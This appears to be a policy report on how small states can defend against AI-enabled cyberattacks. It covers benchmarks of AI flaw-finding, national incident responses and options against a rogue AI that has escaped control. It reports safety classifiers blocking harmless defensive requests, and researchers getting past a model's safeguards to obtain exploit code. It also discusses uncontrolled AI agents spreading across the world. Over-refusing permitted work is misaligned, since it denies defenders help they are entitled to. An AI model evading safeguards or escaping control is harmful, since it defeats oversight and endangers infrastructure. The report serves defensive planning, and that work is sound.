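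The organisers immediately released four of the programs for anyone to use. One program from the contest, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary of a post by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security. But the download doesn't include the AI model it uses. Axios reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the contestants more than $1 million in credits for their models. The third-placed team mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

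A state can find some software flaws using only open-weight models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system that relies solely on such models and found five unreported flaws. Three were memory leaks, which usually waste memory rather than let an attacker in. The system also did substantially worse when general-purpose models replaced the ones its developers had specially trained, so a state would need people who can do that training.

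### What help the weaker models had

After Anthropic presented Mythos's discoveries in April 2026, several groups tested whether weaker models could find the same flaws. Their results appear to conflict because the models received different amounts of help. The table covers these tests and a later one on Windows.

| Test | What the models received | Result for weaker models | False or unhelpful reports |
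|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with background | All eight found the FreeBSD flaw; one fully explained a subtler OpenBSD flaw | Repaired code flagged in 12 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Best open-weight model made the right function its main finding in one of 16 runs | Most runs blamed other code |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, and tools for reading it | Kimi K2 found none of six flaws in 18 attempts | 21 reports, none of them the flaw in question |
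| Fort, second test | All the code, and general advice on common flaws | Several real bugs in FreeBSD | Hundreds of findings, mostly unchecked |
| Kim and colleagues | Windows components without source code, and analysis tools | 13 to 19 flaws per open-weight model | 21 to 53% of reports invalid or repeated |

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. He has an interest in that conclusion because he founded AISLE, which sells such a system. In his first test, the models saw only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The function copies data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that it fits, and the prompt pointed out that the length came from the network. This made the flaw much easier to recognise than it was for Mythos. When Fort then showed six of the models the repaired function, most still reported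 a flaw.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, argues that hints of this kind give away most of the answer. Semgrep gave five models whole files, and none reliably identified either flaw. The five included three leading closed models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.6, missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. The experiment therefore shows more about how hard the search is than about open-weight models in particular.

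The same caution applies to *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026). GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in only five of 18 attempts. The Kimi K2 version they tested dated from July 2025, a year before Kimi K3. They report one success for Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list for it belongs to a model from May 2025.

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the complaint about hints by having a very small OpenAI model scan the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, without telling it where to look. For each of the kernel's roughly 35,000 files, the model wrote a briefing, searched for flaws, and then reviewed its own findings sceptically several times. The scan took ten hours, and all the work in the article cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings survived the review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 that looked most promising, with help from AI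 coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old.

The sceptical review reduced false reports, but correct detections also fell. Three open-weight models took part in both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw. They wrongly flagged the repaired code in four of nine runs in the first test and one of nine in the second. They found the real flaw in all nine runs in the first test but only six of nine in the second. The second test used whole files, which may explain some of the misses.

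*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) is the best recent comparison of how well AI models find software flaws. Seven models searched twelve Windows components and had to prove each flaw by crashing the system. A separate program then tried to reproduce the crash. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found 19. DeepSeek was the cheapest, at $11 per flaw, and 79% of its reports were valid and new. For Kimi K3, that share was 47%, but ten of its 16 rejected reports failed because the demonstration took too long to build, so those flaws may have been real.

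Running the cheaper model for longer would not close the gap. DeepSeek found ten flaws in the first third of its budget, seven in the second and two in the last, while GPT-6 Sol found 43 in its last third. Fixing all 19 flaws DeepSeek found would still leave an attacker at least 97 of the 116 that GPT-6 Sol found.

A government has a better chance against attackers with its own custom software, because it has the source code and the attacker may not have a copy of the program. In the Windows tests, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws when the researchers removed the names that help analysts understand compiled code. The government can also check its code without sending it to an outside provider. SRLabs, a German security company, ran a small open-weight model on a laptop and got about as many findings from two applications as it did with much larger cloud models, but only after building the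 right software around the small model.

Weaker models can therefore find some flaws before an attack, and cheaply enough that a state has little reason not to try. But people need to check the models' reports, and a better-equipped attacker will still find flaws that the models miss.

### Separation, offline copies and manual work

Repairs cannot protect a system from flaws that only the attacker knows about, and they protect only a few systems in the first hours after a fix is released. In both cases, a government has to limit what an attacker can reach. If only 50 of its 1,000 systems accept connections from the internet, about 44 of the 871 still unrepaired on day 1 are directly exposed. Staff can also repair the 50 internet-facing systems first. If they halve the number still unrepaired every six hours, about three are left after a day.

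Some restrictions protect against whole groups of unknown flaws. Kim and colleagues found that three Windows components that read disks and disk images accounted for 186 of the 248 findings. An attacker would typically use such a flaw by getting someone to open a disk image or plug in a USB drive. An office that blocks disk images and USB drives closes that route even if it doesn't know about any of the flaws, although the attacker can look for another route.

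A state also needs to divide its internal networks. In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting product. The program spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also stole administrators' passwords from infected machines and used them to enter machines that had been patched. One unpatched machine could therefore bring down hundreds of patched ones. Firewalls between departments, and separate administrator accounts for each, would have contained much of the damage. Power stations and waterworks can go further and use a one-way link, with a light transmitter at the plant and only a receiver in the office. The office can read the plant's measurements, but no software can send a command back over the link.

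NotPetya also reached Maersk, a Danish shipping company, and wiped the directory of its users and computers from about 150 servers around the world. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the server there. A government should keep at least one copy of essential data unplugged at all times. Intruders may have altered the data long before anyone notices them, so the government should keep copies of different ages, some more than a year old. Restoring services from these copies also takes preparation.

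Some services also have to continue while the computers are down. In December 2015 Russian hackers took control of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Highly automated services may have lost both, and staff working by hand can rarely handle the normal load. A government therefore has to decide in advance which services must continue and at what level. It also has to keep the manual controls, paper records and trained staff those services need, and practise running them with the computers turned off.

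## Stopping an attack and recovering from it

When hardening fails, a government has to cut off the affected systems, remove the intruder, restore its services and deal with the source of the attack. The best evidence of how well states do this comes from attacks by human hackers. In April 2022 Conti, a criminal group probably based in Russia, encrypted the data of Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. That July, Iranian hackers tried to wipe the Albanian government's computers. Ukraine has faced Russian attempts to destroy its systems since the start of 2022.

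### Isolating systems

Isolation means disconnecting machines so that the intruder can't reach others or send data out. Speed matters most at this step because criminals now hand over a hacked network to their partners in seconds, so software has to act before people can discuss it. A preset rule can be enough, such as one triggered by bulk encryption or by an account that logs in from two continents within a minute.

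Such rules sometimes disconnect the wrong machine. Suppose a mistaken disconnection costs C, leaving a real intruder connected costs L, and the chance that an alert is real is P. Disconnecting is then cheaper on average if

P > C / (C + L).

For an office computer, C might be $100 and L $100,000, so disconnecting it is worthwhile even if only 0.1% of alerts are real. For a hospital's records system, with a C of $500,000 and an L of $5 million, about 9% of alerts would have to be real to justify disconnecting it. In the earlier example, 0.9% of the detector's alerts were real, which is enough for the office computer but not for the hospital system. If a modest AI model sorts the alerts first, about 15% of those it passes on are real, which is enough for both. These costs are invented, and money is a poor measure of the harm from a delayed operation, but the example shows why different systems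 need different rules for when to disconnect.

Albania isolated all its government systems, according to AP's *Cyberattack blocks Albania's public online services* (2022). This was disruptive because 95% of government services were online, as noted in *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. *Albania was hit by a new cyberattack and blames Iran* (Paganini, 2022) reports that when attackers hit the police in September, the authorities also shut down computer control systems at seaports, airports and border posts.

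An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can trigger it on purpose and let the government do the damage. The rule should therefore limit how many machines the software can disconnect without a person's approval. Someone authorized to give that approval has to be on duty at night.

*The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) reports that Costa Rica's finance ministry had been dealing with Conti's attack for days before the ministry responsible for technology learned of it from Conti's own announcement. Jorge Mora Flores, then the country's director of digital governance, said poor communication between agencies had made it easier for the attackers to reach other agencies. The attack affected 27 government bodies, nine of them severely.

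If the intruder is an imported AI that the state installed, staff can cancel its passwords and shut down the machines it runs on. The software they use for this must not depend on the same AI.

### Removing the intruder

Removing an attacker completely matters more than removing them quickly. Albania called in Microsoft's response team, which found that the attackers had probably entered in May 2021 through a server that lacked a fix for a flaw known since 2019 (Microsoft, 2022). They installed several web shells, small programs that let an outsider run commands through a web page. They also created an account with a name like those of Microsoft's own monitoring accounts and let it act as the owner of other people's mailboxes. Deleting only the web shells would have left that account in place.

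If an intruder has ten ways back in and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding them all. If their chance of finding each one is 99%, their chance of finding all ten is 90%. An advanced AI could help with this search, especially if the intruder is an AI that adds new ways in while staff remove the old ones.

The alternative is to erase the machines and rebuild them from clean copies, which doesn't require finding every hiding place. But the copies must be older than the intrusion, which in Albania meant more than fourteen months old. Staff also need to save the logs before erasing anything, because no one can tell from an erased machine how the intruder got in.

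Stolen passwords still work after a rebuild unless staff cancel them. In Costa Rica, a second criminal group, Hive, used credentials stolen earlier from the social security fund, which runs the public health system. The fund had to take its systems offline on 31 May, about six weeks after the first attack became known. Mora Flores thought the change of government on 8 May, which broke up the response teams, gave the criminals their opportunity.

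### Restoring services

Software can reinstall a thousand computers overnight, but people have to check that the restored data is correct. They can start with the services that the government listed as essential before the attack. Reconnecting too early is a serious mistake, because an intruder who is still inside can force a second shutdown.

Governments face strong pressure to take that risk. Lostri and Wood cite estimates that delayed trade cost Costa Rica between $38 million a day and $125 million in two days. The government had also spent more than $24 million on its response by June 2022. Even a crude substitute for a lost service can relieve some of the pressure. When an attack in November 2022 took down the government network of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, officials opened Gmail accounts and did much of their work on paper. About three and a half weeks later, 70% of the servers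 were back.

### How Costa Rica, Albania and Ukraine coped

| | Costa Rica | Albania | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Criminals | Iranian state hackers | Russian state hackers |
| Main losses | Tax, customs and health systems | Online services for a time, and stolen email | Hundreds of wiped computers in early 2022; a mobile network with 24 million customers in 2023 |
| Recovery | More than two months for the main services; incomplete after eight | Weeks | About a week for the mobile network |
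| Helpers | Spain, Israel, the United States, Microsoft, Cisco | Microsoft, the United States, private security companies | The United States, European states, Microsoft, Amazon and others |
| Preparation | Cooperation agreements, but weak reporting rules | Little, although most services had just moved online | Years of earlier attacks, data moved abroad, foreign experts already on site |

Ukraine had the most dangerous attacker of the three and was the best prepared. An American team had been searching Ukrainian networks since December 2021. A week before the invasion, parliament changed the law to let government data move to commercial cloud services abroad. Russia hit a government data centre with a missile early in the war, but copies of important data were already leaving the country. In April 2022, Ukrainian specialists stopped an attack on the electricity grid with help from Microsoft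 and ESET, a security company from Slovakia, a country with no frontier AI developer.

Costa Rica suffered the longest disruption even though its attackers were criminals. A Costa Rican quoted by Q Costa Rica said some of the country's public bodies had nobody working on cybersecurity. Preparation therefore seems to matter at least as much as the type of attacker, but three cases are too few to be sure, especially since the attackers had different goals and Ukraine received far more help than most countries could expect.

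Albania's success is also less certain than it looks. Microsoft estimated that the attempted destruction affected less than 10% of the systems, but it had taken part in the response it was judging. On 7 September, Rama (2022) told Albanians in *Video Message of Prime Minister Edi Rama* that all systems were fully operational again, but the police systems came under attack two days later. The evidence that Albania learned from these attacks is better. The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that when Iran attacked for a third time in December 2023, Albania was resilient enough to avoid severe consequences.

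Help came fastest where the countries had already agreed on it. Under an existing agreement, Spain sent Costa Rica a technical team and 100,000 licences for software that blocks ransomware. The larger American package of $25 million, which included a national security operations centre, came almost a year after the attack, as The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) shows. Albania got an American team of about two dozen people only after the second attack, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* (2023). FDD's *U.S. Helps NATO Ally Albania Combat Iranian Cyberattacks* (2023) adds that the team stayed three months and helped expel intruders from the networks.

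### When many countries need help at once

These attacks show that a country can lose much of its government network and recover without advanced AI, but not how it would cope with an AI that attacked dozens of countries in the same week. The Iranian hackers spent more than a year inside Albania's network before trying to destroy anything, and Costa Rica had weeks between its two main attacks. An AI might give defenders only a few hours. It might also have no demand that anyone could meet and no reason to stop.

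Helpers would also be scarce. Sugden reports in *Iranian-Backed Attacks on Albania Highlights Need for Cyber Capacity* that by May 2022 the American military had carried out 28 operations like the one in Albania, in 16 countries. If all the world's helpers together could field ten such teams for three months at a time, and sixty countries needed one on the same day, the last ten countries would wait fifteen months for a team.

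Even those teams might not be available. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. Before they knew the source, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. One week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world. Many thought current American capabilities would be insufficient. The exercises are evidence of how officials might reason, not of what such an attack would do. But officials who doubted they could protect their own networks would probably be slow to send experts abroad.

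Software is easier to share than people are, because once someone has made a fix or a tool for finding the intruder, sixty countries can get it as quickly as one.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that middle powers set up cross-border rapid-response teams, because siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to its best models in a crisis. These teams would help if an attack hit some members harder than others. In a global attack, all members would be short of help at the same time, so each state needs enough staff of its own to isolate its systems and restart the most important services.

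### Reaching the source

A state can block traffic from the machines attacking it, but the attacker can rent or hack others. If the AI runs abroad, stopping it takes action by its operator or by the state where it runs, or an attack on foreign territory.

A responsible operator is the easiest to deal with, since it can switch the AI off as soon as it learns what is happening. Criminals won't do that, so the victim has to rely on foreign police. Costa Rica could not have shut down the ransomware group Hive alone. American, German and Dutch authorities, working with Europol, did so in January 2023, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. That was about eight months after Hive attacked Costa Rica's health system.

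If the host state is behind the attack, the victim can try to punish it. CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica* reports that Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and that the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Albania also considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause, according to a Politico report relayed by Dissent (2022) in *Albania weighed invoking NATO’s Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack*, but none of this prevented the later attacks.

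No part of a counterattack should be automatic. The attacking machine may be a hacked hospital server in a friendly country, and a program that struck back within a second would damage the hospital. Blocking traffic is safer because the government can easily reverse it.

### States unwilling or unable to act

The UN Charter prohibits a state from using force on another's territory, with exceptions for consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments claim that self-defence also covers force against a private group in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* gives as examples Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011.

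Supporters of this doctrine argue that a state shouldn't have to endure repeated attacks because another government can't or won't control its territory. The doctrine has roots in the law of neutrality, under which a neutral country had to stop armies at war from using its land. By analogy, if a criminal group used an AI running in a foreign data centre to cause deadly failures in hospitals, and the host government did nothing, the victim state could claim a right to destroy the data centre.

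Many states and lawyers reject the doctrine. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence under the UN Charter as a response to an armed attack by another state. Brazil and Mexico have also objected at the UN that the doctrine widens the self-defence exception so far that it threatens the general ban on the use of force.

Terranova's own objection is to the word "unable", because a lack of resources can count as inability and few governments have the resources to stop an advanced AI. The poorest countries would therefore be the most likely to suffer foreign attacks on their territory, even if they had done nothing wrong. Terranova would prefer to drop inability as a ground for using force. A victim would then need the consent of a government that wanted to stop the AI but couldn't. Such a government would often have good reason to agree, and the two states could settle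 the terms before a crisis.

The doctrine would rarely apply to the kinds of attack seen so far. Most states would accept that a cyber operation is an armed attack if it kills people or causes serious injury or major physical damage. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal fell far short of that. If an AI acted against its operator's wishes, lawyers would also have to decide whether anyone had carried out an attack. International law allows some responses short of force, called countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but a state can use them only against another state that has broken its own obligations.

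For a state without its own AI, the doctrine is probably more of a danger than a help. The state can't realistically bomb a data centre in Virginia, but a stronger country might one day claim that the state was unable to control a foreign company's data centre on its own soil. The state can weaken that claim cheaply by keeping a list of large data centres, giving an official the legal power to close them, and making sure that engineers know how to cut the power.

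### An AI beyond human control

The hardest case is an AI that has copied itself to computers around the world and that nobody can switch off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three drastic responses. Vermeer chose ones that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and considered them only for an AI that threatened human well-being on a huge scale.

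The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. This produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. But each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take roughly 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the public lost its electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

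The second response is to shut down the internet so that the AI can't spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, but many of these networks are outside the United States.
- The operators of the root servers, which support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the twelve operators are American, but an AI could use the numbers directly.
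- Governments could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and over 1,000 such buildings, and traffic would find other routes.

All three would disrupt the services that people needed to fight the AI, and none would remove it from computers it had already reached.

The third response is to release another program. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would track down the hostile AI's copies and delete them. He thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, but they don't exist yet and might escape control. A hunter limited enough to be safe might also be too weak to stop its target, although it could run on whole data centres while the target had to steal computing power.

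A small state could do none of this on a global scale. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but the same objections apply. Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan each host a root server operator, so they could take part in a joint shutdown but could not cause one alone. Building a hunter would probably take frontier AI, so the equal-capability argument is strong here. A state without such AI would have to let somebody else's hunter into its networks.

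A small state can disconnect itself from the internet. In January 2011 Egypt's government took almost the whole country offline within hours by ordering a few internet providers to cut service. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD estimated its direct cost at at least about $90 million. The cost would be higher today for a government that keeps its data in foreign clouds, as Ukraine does, or uses AI that runs abroad. Disconnection also comes too late if copies of the AI are already inside the country. A government could prepare by deciding which links must stay open and testing whether hospitals and power stations can work without the rest.

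Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing up networks, which are the ones most governments control. Each would protect only part of the world, but many governments acting together could deny the AI a good deal of computing power. Vermeer concludes that planning with partners in advance would make such responses possible, and that prevention is especially important because there are no reliable remedies.

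### Deterrence and threats against data centres

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a proposal for "kill switches" that would let allied middle powers destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access to AI. The switches are meant to enforce a bargain over access, but a state could make a similar threat to deter an attack.

The United States would first have to accept the arrangement. An ally that carried out the threat would be attacking a far stronger country, so the threat might not be believable. If it were, it could start a war. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere. An unaligned AI may not respond to threats, although a threat might make its developer take more care.

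Other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster and becoming more resilient over winning or slowing the race to advanced AI. Their advice suits a small state even better, since a small state can do little to win or slow the race. Resilience can also deter a human enemy, who gains less from an attack if the victim recovers within days. Unlike a threat of retaliation, this can work even if the victim doesn't know who the enemy is.

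## Securing the use of AI built by others

Some defensive tasks need better AI than a small state can build, so the state has to get that AI from somebody else. In June 2026 many governments learned how quickly they could lose access to such AI.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations to use for defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States. The order included no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

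The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, but if it is right, the administration cut off the rest of the world over a fairly minor finding. Leicht thinks the administration was worried about security at home, chose export controls because they were quick, and gave little thought to allies. A state can therefore lose access without having done anything to offend Washington.

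The government eased its controls in stages. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" American firms on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still talking to the government about supplying Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. On 1 July the company said only that access to both models was restored, so it is unclear whether those partners have access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

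### What defenders abroad lost

Fable 5 had been available for three days when it became unavailable for nineteen. The immediate damage to defence was small because Anthropic's other models kept working, so a foreign security team could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which it had probably been using the week before. Businesses that had already built the new models into their work were hit harder. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that using a different cloud company therefore gives no protection.

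Access to the Mythos models was a bigger problem, and it began before June. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to the American and British governments and about fifty mostly American organisations. Australian agencies got a briefing but no access, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries could have access. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* names fourteen of the countries, none in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also included.

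Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and the export order came ten days later, so some had probably not started using Mythos Preview. It is also unclear whether the others lost access to it. Anthropic said that the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe an end to all foreign access to Mythos.

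By early June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Other countries benefit from the fixes, but a government without access couldn't use the model to search its own software.

Britain probably got early access partly through its skill at testing models, since AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Even so, British users lost access to the models in June, along with everyone else.

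### How far behind the open-weight models are

The obvious fallback is an open-weight model. AISI estimates how far behind these models are by finding older closed models that did about equally well on the same tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long attack going, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

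The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, found something similar for general abilities. CAISI (2026) compares GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting browser flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2.

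This delay is hard to measure in months. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so in July, which suggests a delay of three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so the delay before an open-weight model can do it reliably is longer.

The gap may be smaller in practice for a defender without special access, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April.

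Other tests suggest that the gap varies with the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But in the later Windows tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found about six times as many flaws as the best open-weight model. A model can match the leaders on a fixed set of problems and still fall far behind them in an open-ended search.

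Open-weight models are at least cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

### Sorting alerts and finding flaws

A few months' delay matters much less for some jobs than for others. In the earlier government network example, a modest, older model removed 95% of the 1,000 daily false alarms, leaving 50 for people to check. If a frontier model left only 25, analysts would save about four hours a day. That would help, but a government could hire another analyst instead. The older model may also discard a real alert from an unfamiliar kind of attack, so staff still need to test it with known hostile events.

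Finding flaws is a race. Suppose that improvements in AI make r more flaws in a government's own software findable each month. The attacker always has the latest model, and the government fixes whatever its own model can find. If the government's model is L months behind, the attacker can find about

r × L

flaws that the government has missed. With five new flaws a month and a delay of six months, that is 30 ways in. Hiring more people to run the older model doesn't help much if the model can't recognise those flaws.

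Now suppose the government has been using a frontier model, loses it for t months, and falls back on an open-weight model. It has already fixed everything that the frontier model could find up to the cutoff, so the number it has missed is

r × min(t, L).

That is about three flaws after nineteen days. The number reaches 30 after six months and then stops rising, because by then the open-weight models have caught up with what the government already knew. Without a fallback, it would reach 60 after a year.

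The figure of five flaws a month is invented, and an attacker without a copy of the software will find fewer. But the example shows that the two jobs have different requirements. Sorting alerts takes a fairly good model that is available every day. Searching for flaws takes the best model, but occasional searches provide most of the benefit, so a short loss of access does little harm.

### Models that refuse to help defenders

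A frontier model is also less useful to a defender if its safeguards block the defender's requests. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They also block ambiguous requests, such as those to find security flaws, because an attacker might ask the same thing. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It says the stricter classifier it added after the June order more often blocks ordinary coding and debugging.

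When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older model. A ministry that pays for Fable 5 and uses it to search its own software for flaws may therefore get the older model's answer. This is why the restricted programmes matter so much for this work.

Commercial models reportedly refused to help investigators examine malicious code after the breach at Hugging Face in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* partly supports this, reporting that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack. However, it doesn't give refusals as the reason, and Hugging Face would have had open-weight models available anyway because it distributes them. The refusals are plausible given how the classifiers work, but confirming them would require the actual requests and replies.

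Even rare refusals would be a nuisance in an emergency. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, an investigation that makes 200 such requests will have about four blocked. Investigators should therefore have a locally hosted model that they can use without anyone's permission.

Running a model domestically also keeps evidence in the country. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, so a government that sends it the logs of an intrusion leaves a copy abroad for that time. But a government that runs a model itself has to control access and watch for misuse, which a provider would otherwise do, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

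### Four ways to get AI

The cost ranges in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski, except for the joint model, where they come from Leicht. The delays and the cost of a shared service are rough judgements.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Capability | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Fees, and whatever the producer state wants in return | Months for a contract, perhaps years for a treaty | The frontier, if the deal includes restricted models | The provider and its government |
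| Open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Perhaps a year | About four to seven months behind on cyber tasks | Nobody, for weights already stored |
| Shared regional service | Perhaps tens of millions per member | Two years or more | The same models, with more computing power | The host state and the other members |
| Jointly built frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | Four years or more | The frontier, if it works | The coalition, and the suppliers of its chips |

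#### Guaranteed access

A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the law. At most, a contract can provide for notice and a refund. Only an agreement with the American government could limit its power to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski want such agreements to include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. An exemption for national cyber defence agencies seems the most realistic, since the government made one for trusted American firms within two weeks.

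The United States could break its promise, and a small state could do little about it. The US may also ask for a lot in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its partnership with the US. Forethought suggests that middle powers use the US's need for their help against China to secure continued access. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends controlling a bottleneck between AI and its real-world effects. The Netherlands already controls a bottleneck in the chip supply through the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of machines that print advanced chips, but most states have nothing comparable.

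A cheaper precaution is to hold accounts with two providers, preferably one from each producer state, so that no single government can cut off both. The state would then have to decide what information it was willing to share with a Chinese company as well as an American one.

#### Domestic computers

The weights of Kimi K3 are now available under a licence that lets others run the model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips, although 24 are just enough to hold it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of large clusters at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so one group of 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A small buyer would probably pay more. Woodward and Rogoyski's much higher range in the table covers sensitive work across the whole government and critical infrastructure,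 not just security.

The chips still come from abroad, and so do new models. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others responded that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', which is a version of the equal-capability argument. Some of these companies profit when people run open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were arguing the opposite in Washington, sell closed ones.

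Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves, because a website that distributes them can shut down as easily as a provider's service can. But a stored model doesn't improve, so if Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, the delay would grow by a month every month.

#### A shared regional service

Neighbouring states can pool their money, as EU members plan to do with four or five centres of about 100,000 chips each. The main benefit for defence is shared spare capacity. Suppose ten states each need one group of chips in normal times and five during a serious attack. Buying separately, they would need 50 groups in total, but 18 shared groups would be enough if no more than two states are ever under attack at once.

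If all ten are attacked on the same day, each gets fewer than two groups instead of five. The host might also keep more than its share. Each member should therefore keep a copy of the weights and at least one group of chips at home.

#### A jointly built frontier model

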